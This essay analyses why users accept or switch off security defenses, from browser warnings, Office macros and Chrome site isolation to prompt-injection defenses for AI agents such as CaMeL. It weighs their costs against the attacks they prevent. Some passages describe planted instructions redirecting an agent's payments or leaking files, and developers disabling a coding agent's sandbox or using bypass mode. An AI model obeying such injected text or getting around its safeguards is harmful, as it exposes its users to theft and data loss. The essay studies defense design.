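Chrome's certificate warning took one click to bypass, while Firefox's took three and showed a picture of a policeman. To test whether such differences mattered, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues showed some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, 2014). The click-through rate fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. The copy left out Firefox's final confirmation box. After allowing for that, they estimated that design explained between a third and half of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates. The policeman made no difference, and 98% of people who made the first click also made the second.

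In August 2014, Google then released a redesigned version of the warning, with a bright blue button for leaving the site and the link to proceed hidden behind the word "Advanced". *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie et al., 2015) reports that the share of warnings people heeded rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later. In an experiment before the release, the new text alone had raised that share by about one percentage point, so nearly all of the improvement came from the layout.

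People didn't understand the new warning much better than the old one. Survey respondents chose between two answers about what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49% chose correctly, which is no better than guessing, compared with 38% with the old text.

Felt and colleagues also couldn't tell which warnings were false alarms, so the people they counted as turning back included some who had given up on a harmless site. Google's measure counted those cases as successes, but a test of an agent would count them as failed tasks. A permission request with a prominent "refuse" button might likewise stop more attacks and more legitimate work, and the refusal rate alone wouldn't show how much of each it stopped.

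The browsers' click-through rates also differed because Firefox saved a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome soon showed the warning again. Suppose someone leaves one site after a warning but accepts another and visits it nine times. Firefox warns about the second site only once, so that person clicks through one of two warnings, or 50%. If Chrome warns on every visit, the same person clicks through nine of ten, or 90%.

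In *A Week to Remember* (2016), Weinberger and Felt tested how long Chrome should remember a user's decision to proceed past a warning. When Chrome remembered it for a week instead of until the browser closed, people heeded 70% of warnings, up from 56%. When Chrome remembered it for three months, they heeded 75%, but they were also more likely to reverse their earlier decision once it expired, which suggests that some of those decisions had been mistakes. Google chose one week. Part of the improvement came from counting fewer repeated clicks through the same warning, but users were also interrupted less often. An agent's permissions could expire in the same way, which would give users an option between "allow once" and "always allow".

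### Limited patience and fading attention

*Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) found that insecure password behavior often resulted from how organizations had set up their security and from users' lack of knowledge, though security departments have often blamed careless users. Someone with several passwords that keep expiring, for example, may write them down because they are too hard to remember. *Making Passwords Secure and Usable* (1997) found that people may get around a security measure that seems incompatible with their work. The developers who disabled a coding agent's sandbox because it blocked their tests fit this pattern.

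Adams and Sasse wanted security departments to talk to users and design protections around their work. That approach could fix a sandbox that blocks a folder by mistake, but it would help less when a security rule forbids the task itself.

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) describes people's willingness to follow security rules as a limited budget. Compliance declines once the rules demand too much, so an organization should ask for effort where it matters most. Suppose an employee will accept ten minutes of security work a day, and passwords and updates already take eight. An agent whose approval requests take five minutes would exceed the budget, but it might be acceptable at a company with fewer rules.

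Failed tasks can use up the budget too. In its developers' test, CaMeL caused an agent to fail one task in twelve. At that rate, someone who gives the agent twelve tasks a day has to do about one of them by hand. The weakness of the budget idea is that anyone can explain a refusal afterwards by saying the budget had run out. To predict whether people will accept a defense, a deployer would have to measure the budget first.

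People also pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), measured this with brain scans and eye tracking over five days. Attention to repeated warnings fell during the day and partly recovered overnight, but declined over the week. However, participants saw 260 warnings a day, far more than most people would see in ordinary use.

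In their second, more realistic experiment, 102 students spent three weeks installing and ranking phone apps from what they believed was an independent app store. The researchers had told them to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps. The students saw about five permission warnings per weekday, roughly a third of them risky. On average, they rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% at the end. The decline was slower among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

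Vance and colleagues' study is better evidence of approval fatigue than Anthropic's tester study because it followed the same people over time. It also suggests that five requests a day may be enough to cause fatigue. But the apps were harmless, so the students may have stopped rejecting them partly because nothing bad ever happened, as would be true for most agent users.

### Warnings with no way to proceed

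Findings about these prompts apply best to agents that ask for approval, and less well to defenses that block an action outright. Someone who ignores a browser warning still reaches the site, so the rates of ignored warnings measure how often people reject advice, not how they react when a defense makes a task fail.

The rate of false alarms should matter in both cases, though. A guarantee-based defense also blocks harmless tasks, so its blocks resemble certificate warnings more than malware warnings. Suppose one task in 10,000 contains an attack, and the defense wrongly stops one task in twelve. Users would then see about 833 wrongful blocks for each attack. Once they learned that the blocks were nearly always wrong, they would probably look for a way around them.

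Users can't override some browser warnings. In 2013 these made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's. They protected sites such as Google, PayPal and Twitter, where a certificate error is less likely to be a false alarm. Akhawe and Felt left them out of the click-through rates, so their data doesn't show what people did next. UC Mini, a browser for Android phones, allowed no overrides. Weinberger and Felt note that its users couldn't reach misconfigured sites, but give no figures on how many switched to another browser.

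Some people may switch browsers to avoid a warning. In an earlier laboratory study, some participants found Firefox's warning so hard to get past that they asked to use a different browser. Felt and colleagues worried that Chrome's redesign would also lead people to switch if they missed the hidden link. They found no complaints about it in Chrome's help center, but they could not count the people who had left.

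## Protections kept on by default despite their cost

In 2022 Microsoft changed Office to block code in downloaded documents, which users had been able to run by clicking one button on a warning. After customers complained, Microsoft lifted the block for a few weeks, then restored it permanently. Google has also kept a protection in Chrome that increases memory use by about a tenth. Developers never adopted, or later removed, some other protections that slowed computers down.

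### Office macros from the internet

A macro is program code inside an Office file. Companies use macros to automate reports and forms, and criminals have used them to install malicious software since the 1990s. The sender of a file can set a macro to run when the recipient opens it, and the macro can do almost anything an ordinary program can (Ducklin, 2022, *Office macro security*).

Under the old default, Office showed a warning with an "Enable Content" button, so an attacker only had to persuade someone to click it. Microsoft already offered a setting that blocked these macros outright, but it was off by default. People without an administrator had to find it in the Windows policy editor or registry.

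The new default resembles information-flow control, because it depends on a label that records where a file came from. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes the steps:

1. Windows adds a label called Mark of the Web to files from the internet, such as downloads and email attachments.
2. If a labeled file is in a folder that the user or administrator has listed as trusted, its macros run.
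3. They also run if a publisher the computer trusts has signed them.
4. If an administrator has set a policy for macros, Office follows it.
5. If the user enabled the file's macros before the change, they still run.
6. Otherwise, Office blocks the macros and shows a warning that has no button for running them.

Blocking macros by a fixed rule based on their source is the closest precedent for a guarantee-based agent defense. The rule stops useful macros along with malicious ones, so part of the user's task fails. The loss is smaller than when an agent abandons a task, though, because the document still opens.

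If a finance department keeps its budget workbook on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, an employee who downloads it through a browser may get a labeled copy whose macros don't run. A colleague who opens it directly in Excel gets no label, and the macros work. Macros could also be blocked in files on a company's own network if employees reached the server by its IP address. According to Ducklin, many organizations had come to treat outside cloud servers as internal ones without telling Windows to trust them.

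### Complaints, a retreat and a return

Microsoft announced the change in February 2022 and brought it to Office's default update channel in June. On July 6 the developer Vince Hardwick asked in a comment thread why he could no longer reproduce the block, and a Microsoft employee replied that the company was withdrawing it because of feedback. Five days later Microsoft confirmed that the withdrawal was temporary, according to No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022).

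The retreat dismayed security specialists. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation called it "a terrible idea" and said she had seen many attackers use macros against civil society groups (The Stack, 2022). Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security researcher, had said in February that macros accounted for about a quarter of ransomware break-ins. Another commenter welcomed the retreat and predicted that small and mid-sized businesses would "implode" under the block because they lacked the large technical teams needed to manage it.

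Withdrawing the defense also hurt people who had prepared for it. Hardwick's company had just paid for a certificate to sign its macros so they would keep working for customers. A vendor that withdraws a defense whenever users complain gives them a reason to complain next time instead of preparing.

On July 20 Microsoft announced that the block would return, and the new rollout began a week later. The block reached slower update channels in October 2022 and January 2023. Microsoft said it had made its documentation clearer for users and administrators, including what to do about files on SharePoint or a network server. So some of the anger had probably come from people who didn't know how to make an exception.

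There were several ways to make one:

- **For one file,** the user can open its properties and tick "Unblock".
- **For a folder,** the user or administrator can list it as a trusted location.
- **For a server,** an administrator can list it as a trusted site for the whole organization.
- **For one author,** an administrator can trust the certificate that the author signs macros with.

Broader exceptions save more work but remove more of the protection. If an administrator trusts a company's whole SharePoint address, anyone who can add a file there can supply a macro that runs. Small businesses also have fewer options, because Office's central macro policies work only with the enterprise version.

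Microsoft doesn't appear to have published how many people unblock files or how many organizations trust whole servers. The default is still in place, but outsiders can't tell how much of the protection remains in daily use.

### What attackers did instead

The security company Proofpoint counted about two-thirds fewer attacks with macro attachments in June 2022 than in October 2021. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Proofpoint saw almost 700 campaigns using ordinary macros in 2021 and nearly as many using an older type of Excel macro, which Microsoft was also blocking.

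Most of that fall came before the new default had reached many computers. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) attributes it to Microsoft's announcements, which gave attackers months to prepare. A few large criminal groups can change these counts substantially, so the timing alone doesn't prove the cause. But the decline continued after the rollout. CyberScoop (2023) reports Proofpoint's finding that macros "barely made an appearance" in early 2023, and IBM (2024) measured a 93% drop over the year in spam carrying documents with malicious macros.

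Attackers turned to container files, such as disk images, and to Windows shortcuts. Campaigns using either rose by nearly 175% between October 2021 and June 2022. Some exploited the fact that Windows labeled the container as coming from the internet but not the document inside it, so Office treated the document as local. Agent defenses have had the same kind of problem. For example, CaMeL's labels failed to follow a secret through a program.

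By 2023 disk images had also become rare, and IBM saw attackers relying more on links, PDF files and an Office flaw that Microsoft had fixed in 2017. Defenders can't block every email with a link or a PDF, because ordinary correspondence is full of them. ITPro's *Number of attacks using Microsoft Office files surges in 2023* (2023) uses data from the security company Kaspersky to report a 53% rise in attacks using malicious Office files, PDFs and similar documents. That count doesn't separate macros from other methods, so it is compatible with IBM's figure.

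The block therefore stopped attackers from using one of their favorite methods, but these figures don't show whether fewer people became victims. A strict agent defense would probably have a similar effect. If attackers can no longer redirect a payment, more of them will try to plant false statements in the agent's summaries, which most such defenses don't prevent.

### Site isolation in Chrome

Google's site isolation protects against Spectre, a type of attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018. A processor saves time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. Spectre exploits these guesses to make the processor access data that a piece of code isn't allowed to read, then infers the data from tiny differences in timing. Code on a web page could use it to read any memory in its process, the operating system's unit for keeping running programs apart.

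Before site isolation, Chrome used several processes, but pages from different sites could share one. If a malicious page contained a frame that loaded a shop where the user was logged in, and both were in the same process, the malicious page could use Spectre to read the user's details from the shop. Site isolation puts the frame in its own process, so the malicious page can't reach the memory that holds those details.

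Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) describe the limits of the guarantee in *Site Isolation*. The guarantee depends on the operating system and hardware to keep processes apart. Site Isolation treats all pages under one registered domain as a single site, so two Google services may still share a process. Images and scripts from other sites can still enter a page's process, because the web has always allowed pages to include them.

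Google also weakened one part of the design to avoid blocking legitimate content. A page could request another site's private data as if it were an image, which would bring the data into the wrong process. Many sites label their files incorrectly, and blocking every such response labeled as data or a web page would have blocked 20% of responses. Chrome therefore blocks a response only if the start of the file also matches the label. This blocks less than 1% of responses, most with no visible effect.

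### Why few users objected

Google turned on site isolation for 99% of desktop Chrome users in mid-2018. *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (Reis, 2018) reported that it increased memory use by 10–13% at the time. A later comparison of Windows users with and without it, in October 2018, found an increase of 9–13%. The figures below come from that comparison.

| | Without site isolation | With site isolation |
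|---|---|---|
| Total memory, typical user | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total memory, heaviest 1% of users | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Time until a page first appears, fast loads | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same after pressing "back" or "forward" | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Few people would notice a delay of a hundredth of a second, or even the twentieth of a second added to the back button. TechSpot's *Chrome RAM usage up more than 10 percent with new Spectre fix* called the extra memory a significant penalty, especially for computers with little to spare. But site isolation did not prompt users and broke few websites. Reis and colleagues received about 20 reports of bugs in it, none serious enough for them to turn it off. Some people with slow computers may have suffered without knowing why, and that count would not include them.

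Google did a great deal of engineering to make the cost this small, in a project that took five years and had around 350 contributors. Chrome keeps a spare process ready so new pages don't have to wait for one, and it lets frames from the same site share a process across tabs. Google also introduced the change in stages, first for browser extensions and for companies that chose to isolate particular sites. It then tried the full version on some users before turning it on for nearly everyone.

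Site isolation also let Google remove other defenses. Browsers had responded to Spectre by making their clocks less precise and disabling a feature needed by some web applications, such as the design program AutoCAD. Chrome had also added checks to the code that runs web pages, which slowed some workloads by up to 15%. With site isolation on, Google restored the clocks' precision and the feature and dropped the checks, so some users and developers gained more than they lost.

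Phones have less memory, so Google chose a narrower version of site isolation for them. Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) announced that Chrome for Android would isolate only sites where users enter passwords. According to Engadget's *Chrome for Android update protects against Spectre-like chip hacks* (2019), this used 3–5% more memory, and Google limited it to phones with at least 2 GB of RAM. Mozilla began bringing a similar design to Firefox in 2021. The Hacker News (2021) quotes a Mozilla engineer who considered separate processes the only way to protect memory against Spectre-like attacks.

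### The 10% rule for slower programs

The best-known claim about how much overhead is acceptable in a defense comes from research on memory corruption. Programs in C and C++ don't automatically check whether they are writing outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. An attacker can exploit this to overwrite neighboring data and take control of the program, for example by sending an input that is too long. Researchers have proposed many defenses, but most have gone unused.

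In *SoK* (2013), Szekeres, Payer and colleagues compared these defenses and concluded that those with more than roughly 10% overhead tend not to be widely adopted. They noted that some people in the field put the limit at 5%, as did the rules of a Microsoft prize for new defenses. The table gives some of their figures for how much longer programs take to run with these defenses.

| Defense | Average slowdown | Largest slowdown | In use in 2013 |
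|---|---|---|---|
| Marking memory as read-only or as data | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Loading shared libraries at random addresses | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack cookies, secret values that reveal some overwriting | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Shadow stack, a second copy of the addresses a program returns to | 5% | 12% | No |
| Loading the whole program at random addresses (32-bit computers) | 10% | 26% | No |
| Baggy Bounds Checking, which checks the limits of each object | 60% | 127% | No |
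| SoftBound with CETS, which prevents all such errors | 116% | 300% | No |

These figures support a stricter rule than the one people quote. Every defense in use had an average slowdown of about zero, while the shadow stack, at 5%, went unused. Szekeres and colleagues write that only solutions with "negligible overhead" are adopted in practice. They list no defenses between 0% and 5%, so the limit could be anywhere in that range, or there might be no fixed limit.

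Slowness may not be the main reason these defenses went unused. Nearly all of them also had compatibility problems with existing software. Some raised false alarms when a protected program used an unprotected library, which would be unacceptable in most products even if the defense caused no slowdown. Baggy Bounds Checking is the only unused defense in the comparison without a listed compatibility problem, but it slowed programs by 60%, so its lack of use is little evidence of whether a defense with a 10% slowdown would be adopted. The slowdown figures are also rough, because most come from each defense's own developers, who used different computers and test programs.

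The best evidence for the rule is address randomization. Most Linux distributions already loaded libraries at random addresses, but not the main program, because randomizing its address as well slowed 32-bit computers by an average of 10%. Speed is a convincing explanation because the distributions already knew the technique and could have applied it more widely. But this is a single case, and distributors made the choice, not users.

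Regehr's *Memory Safe C/C++* lists other possible reasons why developers leave such defenses unused. People may give a slowdown too much weight because it is immediate, while the losses from an attack come later. The tools may also crash or raise false alarms, or developers may be used to working without them.

Site isolation's overhead of about 10% doesn't contradict the rule because it is in memory, which Szekeres and colleagues thought mattered much less than speed for most applications. Google's decision to drop the checks that slowed some workloads by up to 15% fits the rule better, but speed wasn't the only reason. New variants of Spectre kept appearing, and Google's engineers doubted that the checks could ever stop them all.

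The 10% limit is a poor guide to how much lost task success people will accept. A program that runs 8% slower still finishes its work, but an agent that completes 8% fewer tasks, as CaMeL's did in its developers' test, leaves some of the work to the user. The limit is more relevant to delay, and CaMeL far exceeded it, taking about 15 times as long as an undefended agent in one comparison. People may still tolerate a slow agent more easily than a slow word processor, because they can do something else while the agent works.

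### Ubuntu removes a Spectre fix

Developers have also relaxed protections against processor flaws after using them for years. In 2025 Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, decided with Intel to remove protection against the Spectre flaw from the Compute Runtime, software that lets programs run general calculations on Intel graphics chips. Wccftech's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel GPU Security Mitigations To Improve Graphics Performance* reports that the removal was planned for Ubuntu 25.10 and was expected to increase speed by up to 20%. Intel's builds already left the protection out.

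The two companies' security teams also said that the kernel, the core of the operating system, already protected against Spectre, so the second layer no longer added enough security to justify the slowdown. People running a modified kernel without that protection would see a warning. Schneier (2025), in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, agreed with the decision because such attacks are hard to carry out and attackers have much easier options. PC Gamer noted that the change affects only certain Linux programs for heavy computation, which tend to run on workstations less exposed to malicious software than a typical gaming PC.

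Canonical and Google each removed a slow defense after another had made it less necessary, so neither decision shows that people will give up a protection just because it is slow. Canonical's decision would be evidence of that if it had removed the kernel's protection too.

A similar argument would be weaker for agents, because a model's resistance to attacks is only probabilistic, and without a strict outer defense nothing would stop the agent's action when the model fails. Deployers might still conclude that such a defense adds too little, since Claude models resisted nearly every attack in the July 2026 injection test even in bypass mode.

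### Conditions an agent defense could meet

Site isolation and the macro block survived under different conditions. Users barely noticed site isolation. The macro block drew complaints, but it had no one-click override, people who needed macros could make exceptions, and Microsoft was willing to bring it back afterward. There are too few cases to tell which of these conditions mattered most.

One condition for keeping a protection on by default is that users don't notice what they lose. Microsoft's block on images that could leak data through their web addresses already meets this condition, and Chrome's limits on which sites its agent can use may meet it too. Prudentia came close on AgentDojo with GPT-5, though it might not in work where plans change more often. Users would see tasks fail with CaMeL, and with FlowSh when it runs unattended, so neither meets the condition.

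**No simple off switch.** Any vendor can meet this condition by leaving the switch out or making it harder to reach. The switch for Windows Vista's User Account Control was hard to find, and most people left the prompts on. Claude Code's bypass mode is easy to turn on unless an administrator has blocked it. Even without a switch, people can still leave for another product, and developers can try a competing coding agent on the same files within minutes.

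Microsoft was in a strong position to withstand complaints about its strict default for Office macros because companies with years of work in macros couldn't easily move it elsewhere, and because it could point to more than two decades of attacks. Makers of stand-alone agents have customers who can switch more easily and a shorter record of attacks to point to. Companies that build agents into products people already depend on, as GitHub, Google and Microsoft do, can probably keep a strict default in place longer despite complaints.

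Exceptions to Office's macro block work well because they last. If 200 employees each open five workbooks a day from the same untrusted server, Office would block macros 1,000 times a day, until an administrator marks the server as trusted. Agent defenses can also have lasting exceptions when agents keep dealing with the same people and organizations. For example, GitHub's workflows can trust a project's regular contributors, and Trident's policies can allow payments only to accounts in a company's records.

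This scheme is harder to apply to an assistant that answers email from strangers. If 40 new people write to it each day, trusting one sender doesn't help with the rest, and the defense is gone if the user trusts them all. The user would have to approve actions one at a time, which brings back the interruptions that Claude Code's users tried to avoid. Users are therefore more likely to accept a strict default in agents that pay known suppliers or maintain a company's own code than in a general assistant that anyone can email.

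## The economics of switching a defense off

An assistant that asks its user to approve every reply to a stranger may prevent an expensive attack, or may waste the user's time for years. A simple formula shows what determines whether such a defense is worthwhile, and why someone might sensibly switch off a defense that saves money overall.

### When a defense pays for itself

For the person choosing, a defense is worth keeping when

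s(p₀ − p₁)L > (u₀ − u₁)V + hc

The left side is the loss the defense spares this person on an average task. The chances of a successful attack per task are p₀ without the defense and p₁ with it, L is the loss from such an attack, and s is the share of that loss the person bears. The right side is what the defense costs them. Task success is u₀ without the defense and u₁ with it, V is the value of a completed task, h is the number of extra approvals per task, and c is the cost of each approval.

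In the CaMeL developers' own test, task success fell from 84% to 77% with the defense on. Suppose, for illustration, that a completed task is worth $5, a successful attack costs $10,000 and the defense needs no extra approvals. The defense then costs 35 cents per task (0.07 × $5). If the person choosing whether to use it bears the whole loss from an attack, the defense breaks even when it prevents one successful attack in about 28,600 tasks. If they bear a tenth of the loss, it must prevent one in about 2,860.

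Between those two rates, the defense saves money overall, but the person who controls it is better off without it. If it prevents one successful attack in 10,000 tasks, it saves $1 per task on average. For an employee who would bear a tenth of the loss, it saves 10 cents per task and costs 35 cents, so the employee has a reason to turn it off. The employer, who bears most of the rest of the loss, would want it on. At that rate, the person who controls the defense must bear at least 35% of the loss to break even.

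Approvals can cost about as much as failed tasks. Claude Code once required six approvals for a small bug fix. At five seconds each, those approvals cost 30 cents if the user's time is worth $36 an hour, not counting the time it takes to return to other work.

If the user can do a failed task by hand, the task's value, V, is only the time and effort the agent would have saved. If the agent fails without anyone noticing, for instance by leaving a sentence out of a translation, the harm may exceed the task's value.

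### Harder tasks, stronger models and wider access

The table uses the same $5 task and $10,000 loss but varies the drop in task success. The second row uses the earlier example in which 30% of tasks need replanning and CaMeL completes none of them. The last two rows use AgentDyn results with GPT-4o.

| Defense and tasks | Task success | Cost per task | Break-even, chooser bears the whole loss | Break-even, chooser bears a tenth |
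|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, developers' test | 84% to 77% | $0.35 | 1 attack in 28,600 tasks | 1 in 2,860 |
| CaMeL, 30% of tasks need replanning | 84% to 54% | $1.50 | 1 in 6,670 | 1 in 667 |
| DRIFT on AgentDyn | 53% to 30% | $1.17 | 1 in 8,570 | 1 in 857 |
| CaMeL on AgentDyn | 53% to 0% | $2.67 | 1 in 3,750 | 1 in 375 |

The agent completes no tasks in the last row, so that row actually shows when it would be cheaper to stop using the agent. Employers who banned OpenClaw made that choice.

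Better models make a strict defense less worthwhile if nothing else changes. The chance of a successful attack per task is the share of tasks that contain an attack multiplied by the share of attacks that succeed. Assume that one task in 1,000 contains an attack and that the defense stops them all. If 8.5% of attacks would otherwise succeed, the rate for the least resistant model in the public contest, the defense saves 85 cents per task, more than the 35 cents it costs. At the most resistant model's rate of 0.5%, it saves 5 cents, which is less than it costs.

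But people also give better models more authority. If the resistant model can move $100,000 instead of $10,000, the defense saves 50 cents per task, which is again more than it costs. Larger sums may also attract more attackers, which would raise the savings further.

Tasks may become more valuable too. If the agent that can move $100,000 does work worth $50 a task, the same fall in task success costs $3.50, and the defense again costs more than it saves. Whether a defense is worthwhile depends on how large the possible loss is compared with the value of the work. Authority that a task doesn't need, such as access to a whole mailbox for an agent that only schedules meetings, increases the possible loss without making the work more valuable. Removing that authority adds protection without reducing task success, so it should usually come before a stricter defense.

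### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

Long before AI agents, Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, applied much the same test to security advice. Experts often called users lazy because they chose weak passwords and ignored warnings. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that users were right to reject most such advice because following it took more effort than it saved. Advice is worth following only if

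ΔCost < Δp · H

where ΔCost is the effort, Δp is the reduction in the chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm to a victim.

Suppose an attack affects 1% of users each year, and each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up. That averages 6 minutes per user per year, so users should spend no more than about one second a day following advice to prevent the attack, even if the advice works every time.

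Checking web addresses to avoid phishing did worse on this test. By the estimates Herley used, 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year. At 10 hours per victim, the average user lost 2.22 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long. Herley also put annual US phishing losses at $60 million, or 33 cents for each of 180 million people online.

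Users didn't bear most of that loss. In the US, Regulation E limited a customer's liability for an unauthorized transfer to $50 if they reported it within two days, even if they had been careless, and several large banks promised full refunds. In the formula for agents, s was therefore close to zero for stolen money, and users mainly risked losing time.

Herley's argument supports defenses that require little effort from users. A site can protect people without involving them by blocking login attempts after repeated wrong guesses, whereas a rule requiring a different complex password for every site takes effort to follow. He also favored directing advice at the people most at risk, as Apple does when it warns targets of spyware.

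One weakness in his calculation is that he treated the losses people suffered at the time as the most that advice could save. Those losses were low partly because banks, email filters and some cautious users were already stopping attacks. If everyone dropped a protection at once, attackers could make more money and would probably attack more often. Similarly, a low rate of successful attacks while many people use an agent defense doesn't show that everyone could safely turn it off.

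### Losses too rare to learn from

Herley thought ordinary users understood their risks better than experts, who dwell on the worst case when the average matters. This is plausible for common problems, because someone who sees dozens of certificate warnings without being harmed correctly learns that most are harmless. But experience is a much poorer guide to a loss that happens once in several years.

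Suppose a user gives an agent 5,000 tasks a year, and an attack would succeed in one of every 20,000 tasks without the defense. In the $10,000 example, the defense saves an average of $2,500 a year and costs $1,750 in failed tasks, so it is worth having. But 78% of users who turn it off will get through the first year without a successful attack, and 47% will get through three years. These users will probably think they made the right choice, because they will have seen no successful attacks and about 350 more completed tasks each year.

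People can also overestimate a risk, especially just after they hear about a deleted inbox. The problem is that users can't tell from their own experience whether they are taking too much risk or too little.

An average also doesn't show who can afford the loss. A large company with thousands of agents can treat a $10,000 theft as a routine expense, but the same theft might leave a freelancer unable to pay the rent. It could therefore make sense for the freelancer to pay more than the average loss to avoid it. Herley's test, which adds up costs and harms across all users, doesn't account for this difference.

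Herley admitted that nobody knew how often most attacks on users succeeded. The formula is hard to use for agents for the same reason. Benchmarks measure how often an attack succeeds once it reaches an agent, but not how many ordinary tasks contain an attack.

### Buyers who can't judge security

A company choosing between two agents can give each a few hundred of its own tasks and count how many it finishes. It can't compare their security that way. If attacks succeed in one of every 20,000 tasks, the company would need about 60,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing even one successful attack. At 5,000 tasks a year, that would take 12 years, and data theft may leave no visible sign.

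Economists have long studied markets in which buyers can't judge quality. If buyers can't tell a good used car from a bad one, they won't pay extra for the good one, so its owner has little reason to sell. Security can work the same way. A vendor that spends money on a strong defense can't easily charge for it, because a competitor can make similar promises about a weak one. Buyers then choose by what they can see, mostly price, speed and task success.

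Competition can also weaken defaults. Suppose two vendors use the same model, and one turns on a defense that lowers task success from 84% to 77%. Reviewers will report that its agent fails more often. Even if the defense would prevent more losses than it causes, some customers will leave, and the vendor may loosen the default to keep the rest. If both vendors used the defense, neither would lose customers to the other, but each would gain customers by dropping it first.

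This is a prediction with limited evidence. Anthropic replaced Claude Code's approval prompts with a check that users notice less, which is consistent with the prediction. But many users were already avoiding the prompts, so competition may not have been the reason for the change.

Several things work against the decline. Large customers have security staff, outside companies publish attack tests, and businesses that deal with agents can turn them away. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase announced that it was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called such agents "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). A bank sees fraud across millions of accounts, so it can judge the risk better than one customer can.

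Access to such accounts is valuable to agent makers, so they have a reason to satisfy the banks. Meta, whose Muse agent offers financial guidance, is developing a standard way for an agent to identify itself and get a customer's permission. The German company Scalable Capital was more permissive and let ChatGPT, Claude and Grok place trades, but users must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. Hong doesn't report how many trades customers refuse, but the ban on withdrawals limits the possible loss whether or not customers read the requests.

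### How much a default changes

If buyers can't judge a defense, many will keep whatever setting the vendor chose. A meta-analysis by Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson, described by Columbia Business School, combined 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default shifted decisions toward it by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, a large effect for such a small change. But the results varied widely between studies, so the average can't predict how many people would keep a particular agent defense.

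Two well-known examples appear in White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*:

| Decision | Default is yes | Default is no | Must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become an organ donor | 82% | 42% | 79% |
| Join an employer's retirement plan | 86% | 50% | – |

When people had to choose about organ donation, nearly as many agreed as when donation was the default. Many people who stayed non-donors when the default was no therefore probably had no objection and just hadn't acted. The same may be true of people who never turn on an opt-in agent defense. A vendor could find out more by asking every new user to choose during setup, with no option selected in advance.

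As White notes, more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects. The effects may also be weaker for agent defenses, because a failed task reminds the user that the defense is on, often when they have the strongest reason to turn it off. A retirement plan takes money from each paycheck but doesn't interrupt the employee's work.

Turning a defense on by default can reduce harm when the burden on users is small. Google's two-step login requires people to confirm their identity in a second way, such as on their phone, so a stolen password isn't enough. Google's Guemmy Kim (2022) reported in *Making you safer with 2SV* that the company had automatically turned it on for more than 150 million people and required it for more than 2 million YouTube creators. Compromised accounts among these users fell by 50%.

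SC Magazine instead interpreted the figure as a comparison between enrolled and unenrolled accounts. Either way, Google didn't assign accounts at random. If it enrolled people who already had a recovery phone number on file, for example, they may already have been more careful than other users. Kim was happy with how users had responded but didn't say how many turned the feature off. Two-step login also rarely stops people from doing what they logged in to do, so its success is weak evidence that users would accept a defense that makes 7% more tasks fail.

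### Who pays when an agent loses money

Defaults would probably be stricter if the companies that set them also bore the losses from attacks. Law and contracts largely determine how much of those losses the companies bear, and in 2025 and 2026 the two moved in different directions.

US banks have shifted losses toward customers. In 2009, Herley quoted a Wells Fargo guarantee to refund 100% of any money an unauthorized person took through its online services. According to Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*, Wells Fargo introduced terms on November 24, 2026 that make customers pay for mistakes by outside AI agents they let into their accounts. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports similar warnings from three other large banks.

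If these terms hold up, the customer's s for stolen money rises from nearly zero to nearly one. A customer who knows this has a much stronger reason to keep a strict defense on. But few people read their bank's terms, and the company that chose the agent's defaults still bears none of the loss. The terms also may not hold up. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents' transactions to test the limits of consumer protection law. One likely dispute is whether a payment counts as unauthorized when the customer gave an agent access but an attacker's hidden instruction caused the payment.

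California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. If a planted email led a company's agent to send out customers' files, the company couldn't blame the agent's autonomy, but it could blame the vendor's design. The customers' lawyers might reply that prompt injection was foreseeable and that the company had turned off an available defense against it. No court has accepted that argument yet, but the possibility gives deployers a reason to record why they disabled a defense.

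European law goes further for some kinds of harm. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, EU countries had until December 9, 2026, to adopt a directive that treats software as a product. A company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand is liable, even without fault, if a defect injures someone, causes psychological harm or destroys their personal data. It can't disclaim this liability in its terms of service. If a defect made an agent wipe a family's photos, the company could be liable. But the directive doesn't cover lost money, so it wouldn't apply to the $10,000 theft in the example.

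The EU had also planned a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by late October lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back.

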